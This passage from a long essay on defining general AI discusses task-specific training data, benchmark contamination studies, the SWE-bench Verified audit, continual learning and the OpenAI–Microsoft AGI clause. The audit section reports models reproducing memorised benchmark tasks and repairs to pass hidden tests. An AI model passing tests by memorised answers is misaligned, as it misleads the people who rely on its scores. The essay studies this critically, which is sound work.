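Developers can prepare a system for one kind of work after another, collecting data for some and buying practice environments for others. If they eventually covered nearly every valuable task, even a system that couldn't handle unfamiliar tasks would rarely encounter one. The condition "without task-specific data" might then fit the idea of general intelligence but make no practical difference.

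Kriuk sees existing definitions as weak because a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to meeting a definition based on performance, and broad enough pretraining can imitate learning well enough to meet some definitions based on learning. He concludes that neither kind of definition is satisfactory by itself. But someone who only wants the work done could reply that such an imitation is sufficient for their purposes.

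How well a system trained on specific tasks would perform depends on how those tasks combine into longer projects. Suppose training covers 99% of the steps in office work, and a month-long project has 200 steps. If the unfamiliar steps are spread at random, only about 13% of projects (0.99²⁰⁰) contain none of them. With 99.9% coverage, the figure is 82%. A system that failed at every unfamiliar step would therefore fail at most long projects in the first case and at nearly a fifth of them in the second. This exaggerates the difficulty, because many unfamiliar steps resemble familiar ones and a system can ask a person for help. Still, the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks matters unless training covers nearly every step and continues to do so as the work changes.

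The tasks left uncovered may also be unusually valuable. When a new disease appears, doctors have to treat patients before anyone has a dataset of cases. A company launching the first product of its kind and a court applying a week-old law also have to act before such data exists, though less is at stake. These tasks may make up a tiny share of all tasks or working hours, but much of the economy's progress depends on them.

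The objection is right about routine work. Someone who wants to know how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs can ignore the condition, as long as developers keep their systems up to date. If developers need a week to prepare a system for a new tax form, the lack of generalisation delays the work by a week, but the same delay would be much worse in an epidemic.

A system trained on everything would satisfy the fixed-weights rule on every task, so that rule can't show whether the system generalises. The system would break the rule against datasets on most tasks, but this doesn't show how it would handle a task for which it had no dataset. The readings about examples and anticipation still distinguish a system that can generalise from one that can't.

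### What systems since 2020 suggest

Drexler expected substantially distinct systems to provide services as different as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, or at least thought that developers could readily build them that way. He found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. His view now looks mistaken for work done with text. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists writing, coding, analysis and interpreting the output of other software among the things that one general-purpose model can do, as Ngo's view of GPT-3 would lead one to expect.

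Drexler was more accurate about how companies would organise learning. Developers train a model centrally, release a version with fixed weights, and later replace it. Some large models also divide work among internal components, much as the 2017 translation system did. Specialised systems also still exist, as Goldfeder and colleagues show with AlphaFold.

Neither of them paid much attention to combining the approaches in one model. GPT-3 came mostly from broad pretraining, so it belongs near the generalisation end of Ngo's spectrum. GPT-6 Astra combines broad pretraining with targeted training for professional work. Ngo had said that the task-based approach might work for law and medicine if developers could gather the right data. Something like this may be happening, but in a single model rather than a separate system for each profession.

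This makes breadth weaker evidence of generalisation than it was in 2020. A single model that could draft contracts, discuss scans and write software would almost certainly have had to reuse skills across tasks then. Today, developers may have prepared the model for all three. It probably also generalises, since no dataset can contain every client's circumstances, but outsiders can't tell how much of its success comes from generalisation and how much from preparation.

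The jobs central to Ngo's argument remain hard to test. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index consist of predefined assignments, while a chief executive has to decide what the assignments should be. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that comes closer to this kind of work. Morris and colleagues describe his "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. They like its emphasis on complex, real-world work but worry that a pure profit target could encourage harmful behaviour.

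The test would also need many repetitions, because a gambler who knows nothing about business could pass it one time in ten by staking the $100,000 on a fair bet that pays $1 million. Repeating the test often enough to rule out luck would be expensive, and the records of earlier attempts would become training data for later ones.

### A wording for the definition

The condition could meet these objections if it required that an AGI can take up unfamiliar tasks, across the range of tasks people do, with about as much task-specific data and help as a capable person would need. This version doesn't restrict how the system works inside, and it allows the system to practise, change its weights or build its own tools after it receives the task.

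AlphaZero fails because it needs millions of games and can learn only board games. GPT-3 fails too, since it needed a hundred examples to unscramble words moderately well. The bundle of specialists fails as it stands, but it could pass if it included a development system that made new specialists without human engineers or much more data than a person needs. The ordinary adult passes for most tasks, as expected, because the limit is based on how much data people need. Astra's results on small video games are encouraging, but they cover only a tiny part of the range of tasks.

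This wording requires the ability to learn but no particular skill at the start. A bright school-leaver would meet it without being qualified to perform surgery. Anyone who wants "AGI" to mean a machine that is ready for work therefore needs a separate standard of performance. A system could meet either requirement long before the other.

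## Checking whether a model has seen the task

Anyone who wants to limit a system's task-specific data has to find out what data it received. The forecasting website Metaculus needs this information to resolve its question about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. One criterion is that the AI must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Developers may train it on other mathematics problems that are "arguably distinct from SAT exams".

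The same system must also pass a demanding Turing test and score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns in sentences refer to. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

Different copies of the question have caused some confusion. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version, gives these criteria for "artificial general intelligence" and includes the limit on SAT exams. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), in a copy from March 2023, has a more modest title but the same criteria, including the limit. Some quotations in online discussions omit the limit without explanation but otherwise match this question. They may be abridged or reflect a later edit, so they are not good evidence that Metaculus dropped the rule.

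Anthony (2020) asked forecasters *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The question was still open in October 2025, when their estimate was 17 October 2027. In Metaculus' list of questions from late July 2026, the estimate is 23 August 2028. A separate question, about the first "general AI system", has a later estimate.

Ten exams is a sensible limit, since a diligent student might work through about that many. But a demonstration of the system would show only its score, not how many exams it had trained on. Practice exams are all over the web, so a model trained on a broad crawl has almost certainly seen more than ten unless its developer removed them. To do that, the developer would have to look for scanned exams, translations and single questions on homework forums, and outsiders would have to trust its report of what it removed. In a dispute, the question's author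 and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote, but they can't count the exams either unless the developer opens its data to them.

### Old datasets and new ones

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) distinguishes test data contamination, where a model has seen the test itself, from task contamination, where it has seen other examples of the same task. For the SAT, training on the questions in this year's exam would be test data contamination, and training on exams from earlier years would be task contamination. Either can make a zero-shot or few-shot result misleading, because the model has seen far more examples than the prompt contains.

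One study tested 12 language models, including five versions of GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5, on 16 datasets in which the model had to choose the right label for a text. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was older than the model's training data, so the model could have trained on it. In the other 56, the dataset was newer.

For each pair, Li and Flanigan checked whether the model beat a program that always gives the most common answer. If 60 of 100 reviews are positive, that program scores 60% by calling them all positive. The models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets. On newer datasets with no sign of contamination, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

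Li and Flanigan also checked whether the newer datasets were simply harder. They removed tasks known to be difficult for language models and measured how well fine-tuned models did on the rest. Those scores had almost no relation to a dataset's age. Li and Flanigan also found that one update to GPT-3 raised its average score on datasets from before 2021 but lowered it on later ones, whereas a general improvement in skill should have raised both.

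There are three ways to look for direct evidence that a model has seen a task: searching its training data, prompting it to produce examples of the task, and checking whether its answers match a dataset word for word. A clear positive result from any of these is strong evidence, but finding nothing proves little, because the examples may be in a different format. Comparing a dataset's release date with the model's training cutoff is more likely to catch contamination, but it also produces more false alarms.

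Some of this direct evidence is weaker than it looks. Li and Flanigan searched the fine-tuning data of Vicuna, a model built on Meta's LLaMA, and found 33 examples of a task on which Vicuna did 10.6% better than LLaMA. But Alpaca, another model built on LLaMA, improved by 24.2% on a task for which they found no examples, so gains of this size can have other causes. They also report a correlation of 0.88 between the number of examples they could extract from a model and its accuracy at turning questions into database queries. More capable models may be better at both memorising text and writing queries, which would produce a correlation even if memorised examples didn't help.

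Their newest model dates from March 2023, and the finding that models barely cope with new datasets is out of date, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's private games show. Comparing old and new datasets is still a useful method.

### Exposure through other models and users

Searching a model's training data may not show whether it learned a task indirectly, from another model's output. Alpaca's developers trained it on text generated by a version of GPT-3, and Vicuna's developers used conversations with ChatGPT. If the older model was trained on a task, some of its skill could pass to the newer one even if none of the original examples appear in the newer one's data.

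Users can also reveal a task to a developer. FOMC, one of the datasets Li and Flanigan used, came out after OpenAI had collected the training data for the GPT-3 series, yet later versions did notably well on it. The dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used the material from those tests to update its models.

A similar worry arose over mathematical research in 2026. *anaguma's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI researchers told the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that an internal model had proved a result about the equations of fluid flow. Buckmaster and a collaborator had spent a year on the problem and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. He asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. A search of the public web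 couldn't answer this, because the drafts were never there.

### How often a concept appears

Exposure is also a matter of degree. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured it for 34 image models in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. Ten of the models could match pictures with text, so a user could have them sort photographs by supplying category names. The other 24 made pictures from written descriptions. Developers called both uses "zero-shot" because nobody had fine-tuned the models for the particular test.

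Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", from 27 tests and counted how often each appeared in five pretraining datasets. They counted an image only if its caption contained the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. The more often a concept appeared, the better the models did on it, but each equal gain in performance required multiplying the number of images.

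Suppose a model recognises a kind of fish 30% of the time after training on 10 pictures of it, 40% after 100 and 50% after 1,000. If that trend continued, it would need 100,000 pictures to reach 70%. Rare concepts therefore remain difficult for models to recognise, and most concepts in the pretraining datasets are rare.

Models might do better on common concepts only because the pretraining data contains near copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test pictures from a dataset of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Performance changed a great deal, but the relation between a concept's frequency and performance remained. It also held in an experiment with entirely artificial images and captions.

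They conclude that results like these aren't zero-shot generalisation. This is right if the term means recognising something that never appeared in training, but no person could meet that standard either. Someone who has never heard of a tench can't name one in a photograph. More importantly, a child may recognise a zebra after seeing one or two pictures, while these models needed far more. The study is therefore better evidence that the models learn inefficiently than that their successes are fake.

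The result also doesn't transfer directly to language models. A picture of a goldfish captioned "goldfish" is almost a worked example of the recognition task, but a news article that mentions a contract doesn't show how to draft one. Counting how often the word "contract" appears would therefore be a poor measure of how much practice a model had at drafting contracts.

### Practice for a kind of test

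As with the ARC puzzles, a developer can prepare a model for a test without using any of the test's own questions. This makes comparisons between models unreliable. Suppose model A scores 70% on a science exam and model B scores 60%, but only A's developer included exam-style questions in training. A tester could train both models on the same extra exam-style questions and test them again. If both then score 72%, A's lead came from practice, not from knowing more science.

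This method corrects the ranking without anyone having to find out what was in the original data. But it can't show whether either model could do the task without practice, because it gives both models practice. It also requires fine-tuning the models, which companies do not always allow for their strongest ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, had several of these problems. OpenAI released it in August 2024, having selected its 500 tasks from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed from an earlier benchmark. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see.

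OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention, and in 18.8%, they checked for additional, unmentioned features. The other flawed tasks had assorted problems.

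In one task, the tests pass only if the repair includes a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A programmer who fixed the bug but gave the function a different name would fail, while a model whose training data included the original repair could pass by reproducing the name.

These flaws limit how high a model can score without contamination. They affect about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84%, or slightly more with lucky guesses. The best score, 80.9%, was already close to that limit, and further gains would increasingly depend on knowing details that a model could hardly work out from the report.

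OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the report did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and a guess about which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the human repair and up to 15 turns to try different prompts. Another model judged how much the answers revealed, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had given the details away. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and repair of one task from its identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word.

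This is convincing evidence that all three models had encountered some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how much their scores depended on it. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce or estimate what each would score without that knowledge. OpenAI also chose 138 tasks that o3 had found difficult, so the rate of flaws in the whole benchmark is probably well below 59.4%.

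The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation's own tests block internet access and delete the part of each project's history that contains the human repair. These measures prevent a model from looking up the answer during the test, but they cannot remove what it learned in training.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which its probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months.

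The human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, leaving 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3% is about 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. About 69 of the broken tasks were flawed mainly because their tests checked too little, which makes them easier to pass. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with a different main flaw, such as a test that enforces an unstated requirement. The model may have guessed the requirement, worked it out from the surrounding code, or seen the original change in training, and there is no way to tell which from its score.

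### Private tests and later tests

After the first audit, OpenAI called for more benchmarks that experts write privately, and gave GDPval as an example. Keeping a test private makes it unlikely that the exact questions are in a model's training data. But OpenAI commissioned GDPval itself, so it has access to the unpublished tasks while its competitors do not. An independent organisation can avoid this conflict of interest, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, the organisation has to send its questions there and trust the developer not to keep them for training.

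Testers can instead use tasks that did not exist when the developer collected the training data, such as bugs that programmers reported last week. They can also ask questions that don't have answers yet, such as what next month's inflation rate will be. They can then compare the model's results on new and old tasks. If it solves 80% of the old bugs and 60% of equally difficult new ones, the gap suggests that it did better on the old bugs partly because some of them were in its training data.

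This comparison depends on knowing when training ended, and developers often update their models later. It also has to be repeated with newer tasks for every new model. More importantly, last week's bug is a new example of a familiar task. A model's score on a private or brand-new SAT can't show whether it has trained on ten SAT exams or ten thousand.

### Tasks invented for the test

The best test of the condition itself is a newly invented task, such as the new card game. Because the task is new, the tester supplies all the task-specific data during the test and can count it. If an adult plays sensibly after a page of rules and three practice hands, the tester can give the model the same page and number of hands.

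This makes it easier to check whether a system can handle unfamiliar tasks than whether it does a familiar task without preparation. The Metaculus criterion requires the latter, so an invented game could not show whether a system meets it.

The task has to differ in substance from what developers expect. Even if a cipher puzzle comes with its own rules, developers can have a model practise on thousands of ciphers with other rules. Published tasks also lose their novelty. Researchers now check their training data against benchmarks such as KOR-Bench, whose cipher questions supply the rules. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks, each with a human comparison.

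### Opening the records

Auditors with access to a developer's records could investigate familiar tasks too, by searching the training data, looking for datasets or practice environments the developer bought for a task, and reading internal plans to see which tasks it anticipated. Developers have commercial reasons to keep such records secret, but auditors could examine them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their conclusions.

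Researchers who have their own training data already do part of this check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near copies, and paraphrased tasks. Paraphrases matter because they can reveal as much as an exact copy. But this comparison doesn't cover a model's pretraining data, which is much larger.

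The table matches these remedies to the five readings of the condition.

| Remedy | No dataset | Fixed weights | No examples in training | No anticipation | No special equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test | No | No | Only for the exact questions | No | Only if the tester controls the software |
| Tasks dated after training | Only if the kind of task is also new | No | Only if the kind of task is also new | No | Only if the tester controls the software |
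| Freshly invented tasks | Yes, for that task | No | Yes, for that task | Partly, since developers may expect the type | Only if the tester controls the software |
| Disclosure to auditors | Yes, if the records are complete | Yes | Can find examples but not rule them out | Partly, from plans and purchases | Yes, if it covers the software |

Anyone with a copy of the model can easily check that its weights stayed fixed by comparing them before and after the test. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders depend on the developer's cooperation. Controlling the test software helps a tester limit which tools the model can use, but the developer may have built others into the service that the tester cannot see.

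An auditor who found 200 SAT exams in a model's training data could say with confidence that the model failed the Metaculus criterion. If the search found only nine, it might have missed others stored in a different form. Even a complete count would not show how much the exams had helped. To measure this, the developer would have to train a second model without them and compare the two, much as Udandarao and colleagues did when they removed similar images. For a flagship model, this would mean paying for another full training run, so a developer would more likely run the comparison on a smaller model and estimate the effect on the large one.

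## Learning after deployment

People learn much of what makes them useful only after they start a job. Some researchers think an AGI must be able to do the same, an ability called continual learning. In their view, a system that can't gain lasting skill from its own work isn't an AGI, however much it knows when it is released.

### What has to last

Suppose a language model starts work in an accounts department, and a colleague tells it that one supplier sends every invoice twice. The model can use this information for the rest of the conversation, much as GPT-3 used the examples in its prompt. The next conversation starts from the same weights but without this information, so the model may pay the supplier twice.

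Efficient learning within one test session has the same limit. A system could master each ARC-AGI-3 game in very few moves, then forget it, and be no better prepared after a year of games than on the first day.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this ability, describes lasting learning with a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the system's weights, s for what it stores outside them, such as notes or saved procedures, and e for its experience. The procedure U uses experience to update the weights, the stored material or both. The aim is to improve later work while keeping useful earlier skills. Those skills are hard to keep when the weights change. Research in 1989 showed that training a network on new material could overwrite what it had already learned, a problem now called catastrophic forgetting.

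The formula allows a system to learn without changing its weights. This is sensible, because an employer wants an assistant to still remember what it has learned about a supplier months later and doesn't care where it stores the information.

### The eager fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, argued for continual learning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks the term AGI caught on as a reaction to narrow AI, such as programs that could only play chess. People wanted an AI that could do everything, and pretraining seemed to offer one because more of it made a model better at almost everything at once.

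Sutskever says these two ideas "overshot the target", because by their standard "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, so they rely on continual learning. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would go through a period of trial and error after its release. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn every job, as opposed to one that can already do every job, and Sutskever agreed.

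His remark about humans applies to only one meaning of AGI. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a system that improves at new types of problem as it gains experience, as humans do. The argument is therefore a good reason to stop equating AGI with a finished expert, but it doesn't show that people lack general intelligence.

Sutskever also thinks current models are poor learners. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A second student does very well after 100 hours, and he expects her to have the better career. Evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but he doubts that it explains how well they learn mathematics or programming, because their distant ancestors did neither.

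Sutskever suggests that people learn well partly because they can judge their own progress. A teenager learning to drive can tell immediately how badly she is doing, whereas a model in training often gets a grade only after it finishes a task. This matters a great deal at work, where nobody grades most of what an employee does. Days after the interview, Sutskever clarified that larger models would keep improving but "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

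### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that AI companies pay to train models in advance on particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI "is not imminent" if they won't.

Patel's best example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel replies that the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and that her next small task would need more training. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to set up separate training for every part of their job.

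Patel considers the objection that teaching a skill once, before release, is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

The objection seems stronger than he allows. If a model needed two hours to learn a spreadsheet program and a million customers each had to wait, the total delay would be two million hours. It would make sense to train even a superb learner once in advance. A company that expects continual learning in three years also has products to sell this year. Its spending on such training is good evidence that models can't yet learn these skills well enough on the job, but little evidence of when they will.

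The other objection is that companies need this training to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make machines learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so the companies must have other reasons for teaching models to make them.

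Whether AGI requires continual learning depends on the definition. Patel defines AGI as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. If most jobs contain tasks like the biologist's, a model that retains nothing it learns after deployment will not meet that definition. Chen and colleagues judge general intelligence by what a model can already do, so they could accept the same model as an AGI. Patel expects gradual progress, with human-level continual learning perhaps 5 to 10 years away.

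### Simulated workplaces

The training Patel describes takes place in reinforcement-learning environments. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer who wants a model to make better slides. The developer buys a working imitation of PowerPoint and a marking scheme, which may come from consultants and designers. The model makes many slide decks, a grader scores each one, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

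Most of this market is private. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for Epoch AI's newsletter and found that a typical task costs $200 to $2,000. An imitation website costs about $20,000, and a good imitation of a complex product such as Slack may cost $300,000. They also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year after September 2025. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

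Wing, an investor, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year, and expects this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring it to $450 million, less than half of the $1 billion discussed. The figure of about $500 million a year for Chinese laboratories' purchases from American data companies also includes other kinds of data, as EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out. These sums are all small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

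Practice in an imitation of PowerPoint is task-specific data for making slides, because its purpose is to make the model good at that task, but it isn't task-specific data for an unrelated program the model has never used. If a model trains on 200 office programs and can then use a new one, it has succeeded without data for that program. The developer may have foreseen that customers would want to use office software the model hadn't seen, in which case the success would not meet the strict rule against anticipation.

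### Does the practice transfer?

Patel's argument is much weaker if practice in many environments produces general skill. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), writes that models trained on automatically checked problems, such as mathematics and code puzzles, develop strategies that look like reasoning. They learn to split a problem into steps and to go back when an approach fails. Nobody has to teach these strategies separately for each subject, and they could help with tasks that no environment covers.

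SemiAnalysis, a research firm, attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to training after pretraining, because o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model. OpenAI may have trained the models on the kinds of work they improved at, so the improvement doesn't show how much better they became at tasks they weren't trained for. GPT-6 Astra's success on private ARC-AGI-3 games is closer to evidence that training transfers to new tasks, although OpenAI could have trained it on similar games.

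People who sell training data are more doubtful about generalisation. Chetan Rane of Scale AI said there is proof of some generalisation but "there are fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to build datasets, believes that models generalise poorly and that laboratories will have to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. All three know the field well, but they also profit if laboratories have to buy more data for every new skill.

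The Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt argues that recent models are becoming more specialised: their programming and mathematics are improving while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or decline. He gives this view only about 40% confidence.

These are mostly observations about finished models, which differ in many ways. A developer could test transfer directly by training two copies of a model, giving only one practice in 200 office programs, and testing both on several programs that neither had used. If the practised copy did much better, the practice would have taught it something general. Some transfer seems likely, since clicking through menus and checking results are useful in most programs. It is less clear whether the practice would also help with work that has a different structure, such as the biologist's slides.

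### Substitutes for lasting memory

Developers can give a model with fixed weights some of the benefits of continual learning. The simplest method is to keep weeks of earlier work in a long prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task builds on days or weeks of experience.

The model can instead write notes, such as "this supplier sends every invoice twice", which the software adds to later prompts. With retrieval, the software searches a store of documents or past cases and adds only those that seem relevant. This works poorly when nothing triggers the right search. For example, a duplicate invoice looks ordinary, so the assistant may pay it without looking for a warning.

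Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions", meaning that developers use a model's strengths to hide a weakness. The weakness here is the inability to store memories, and GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. As one possible remedy, they suggest adding a small set of weights that keeps changing as the system gains experience.

Their criticism seems too harsh where notes are enough. Pilots use checklists, and we still say they have learned to fly. But some skills are hard to put in writing. A note saying that macrophages look grainier in this laboratory's slides would help the biologist's assistant very little, and labelled pictures might help more. The best test is whether the assistant handles slides it hasn't seen better in its sixth month than in its first.

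Periodic retraining changes a model's weights, so it can teach skills that notes can't. A developer collects data from months of use and trains a new version on it. But the new version arrives months later, and the developer is unlikely to include data on the habits of one accounts department.

### Retraining overnight

Now suppose the assistant retrains itself. While processing invoices during the day, it records its mistakes and its colleagues' corrections. At night it writes practice invoices that resemble the difficult ones, grades its own attempts, and adjusts its weights. By morning it handles the difficult invoices correctly.

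This assistant changes its weights and builds a dataset for the task. The reworded condition allows both, as long as the assistant needs only about as much task-specific data and help as a capable person would.

The invoices an assistant invents for practice count as task-specific data, just as AlphaZero's games against itself do. An assistant that can learn the task from forty real invoices and a few hundred invented ones comes close to the human standard, but one that needs a million invented ones fails it. An employer who sees only the results may not care how much practice the assistant needed.

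Help from people also matters, because an engineer who has to write a new grader for each kind of document is doing part of the learning. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks systems in five tiers by how little they depend on such help. In the first and lowest tier, fixed rules determine what a system learns from and when it updates. In the third, the system adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields without people designing a new procedure for each. *Continual Learning Exam* places current assistants such as Codex in the first tier, with signs of the second. The overnight assistant would need to reach the third to meet the condition across many kinds of work.

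Kriuk sets a stricter standard for what he calls adaptive intelligence, which ideally has no settings that a human has to tune. The assistant would fall short of this ideal if its developers had chosen how strongly each night's practice changes its weights. But a setting that they choose once and use for every task seems harmless, because only settings that someone must adjust for each new task amount to task-specific help.

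The delay is another weakness. Suppose the assistant processes 400 invoices a day, and a new rule affects one in ten. If it can learn only at night, it will make up to 40 mistakes before morning, whereas a person could stop making the mistake after the first correction. Combining notes during the day with retraining at night would avoid most of these mistakes.

The assistant must also recognise its mistakes. If it grades its practice by a wrong rule, each night's practice will reinforce that rule. AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of a game determine who won, but an accounts department has no comparable test of whether work was done correctly.

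### Tests of learning on the job

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI agents learn from a series of assignments. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a processor design, then diagnoses a bug, repairs it, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers. To pass an assignment and reach the next, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items.

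The weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes and skills from one task to the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the assignments. With feedback and a second try after each failure, it passed 47.7% and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks.

These results are weaker evidence of learning than the benchmark's name suggests. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and finish 24% of the tasks (0.75⁵), almost the same as Opus 5. Learning could still have offset the longer checklists in later assignments. To check, testers would have to erase the agent's notes before each task and compare the scores. The benchmark's paper describes this test but leaves it for later work.

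Scores depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. With feedback and a second try, six models averaged 28.2% in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Any ability to learn on the job therefore depends partly on the harness, which controls what information the agent keeps and when it receives that information again.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) is better designed to isolate learning. Its agents work through sequences of 100 tasks and update a store of skills after each one. The testers compare these results with those from a run in which the agents do each task independently, so the difference measures the benefit of experience.

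*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods by which agents write reusable skills from experience, using 20 tasks. With every method, agents did better than they did without written skills, which is direct evidence that agents with fixed weights can gain something from earlier work. But no method was best on all tasks and models, and stronger models did not consistently write better skills. The methods helped most on tasks with a clear, repeatable procedure and did poorly on open-ended ones. Written skills therefore seem to work best for routine tasks, which are also the easiest for a developer to teach in advance.

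### The five cases

| Case | What it keeps after release | Lasting skill from its own work |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Nothing, unless its developers resume training | No |
| GPT-3 | Nothing beyond the prompt | No |
| Bundle of specialists | Nothing, until its developers add a specialist | No |
| Ordinary adult | Knowledge, habits and skills | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes, if its software saves them | Not shown |

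A harness that preserved Astra's reasoning helped it within each ARC-AGI-3 game, but this doesn't show that it would get better at a job over six months. *Continual Learning Exam* did not include Astra, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 33.2% of its assignments when given feedback and a second try.

The adult easily meets this criterion, but people with Korsakoff's syndrome may not, so it is too strict as a test of intelligence in general. It is a much more reasonable requirement for a machine meant to take up any job a person can learn. Someone who forgot each day's lessons overnight could still play a new card game from a page of rules, but could not complete six years of surgical training.

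## Who decides that AGI has arrived

Nobody has the authority to rule that a system is AGI. Researchers can argue about whether a machine must keep learning on the job, but companies and governments can ignore them unless the terms of a contract or law depend on the answer. Until April 2026, some terms of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, one of its main investors, depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

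### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use and sell its technology. According to OpenAI's public account of its structure, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before OpenAI attained AGI, which its charter defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The board belonged to a non-profit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, and the limit on Microsoft's rights was meant to keep the most powerful systems out of one investor's control.

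Deciding whether AGI had arrived was a difficult job for OpenAI's board because the charter's wording leaves so much open. The board also had an interest in the outcome, since declaring AGI would free OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial threshold for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would count as having reached AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its early investors were entitled to. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence but is poor evidence of it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, which doesn't require AGI. The threshold makes more sense as a rule for when the early investors have received their full return.

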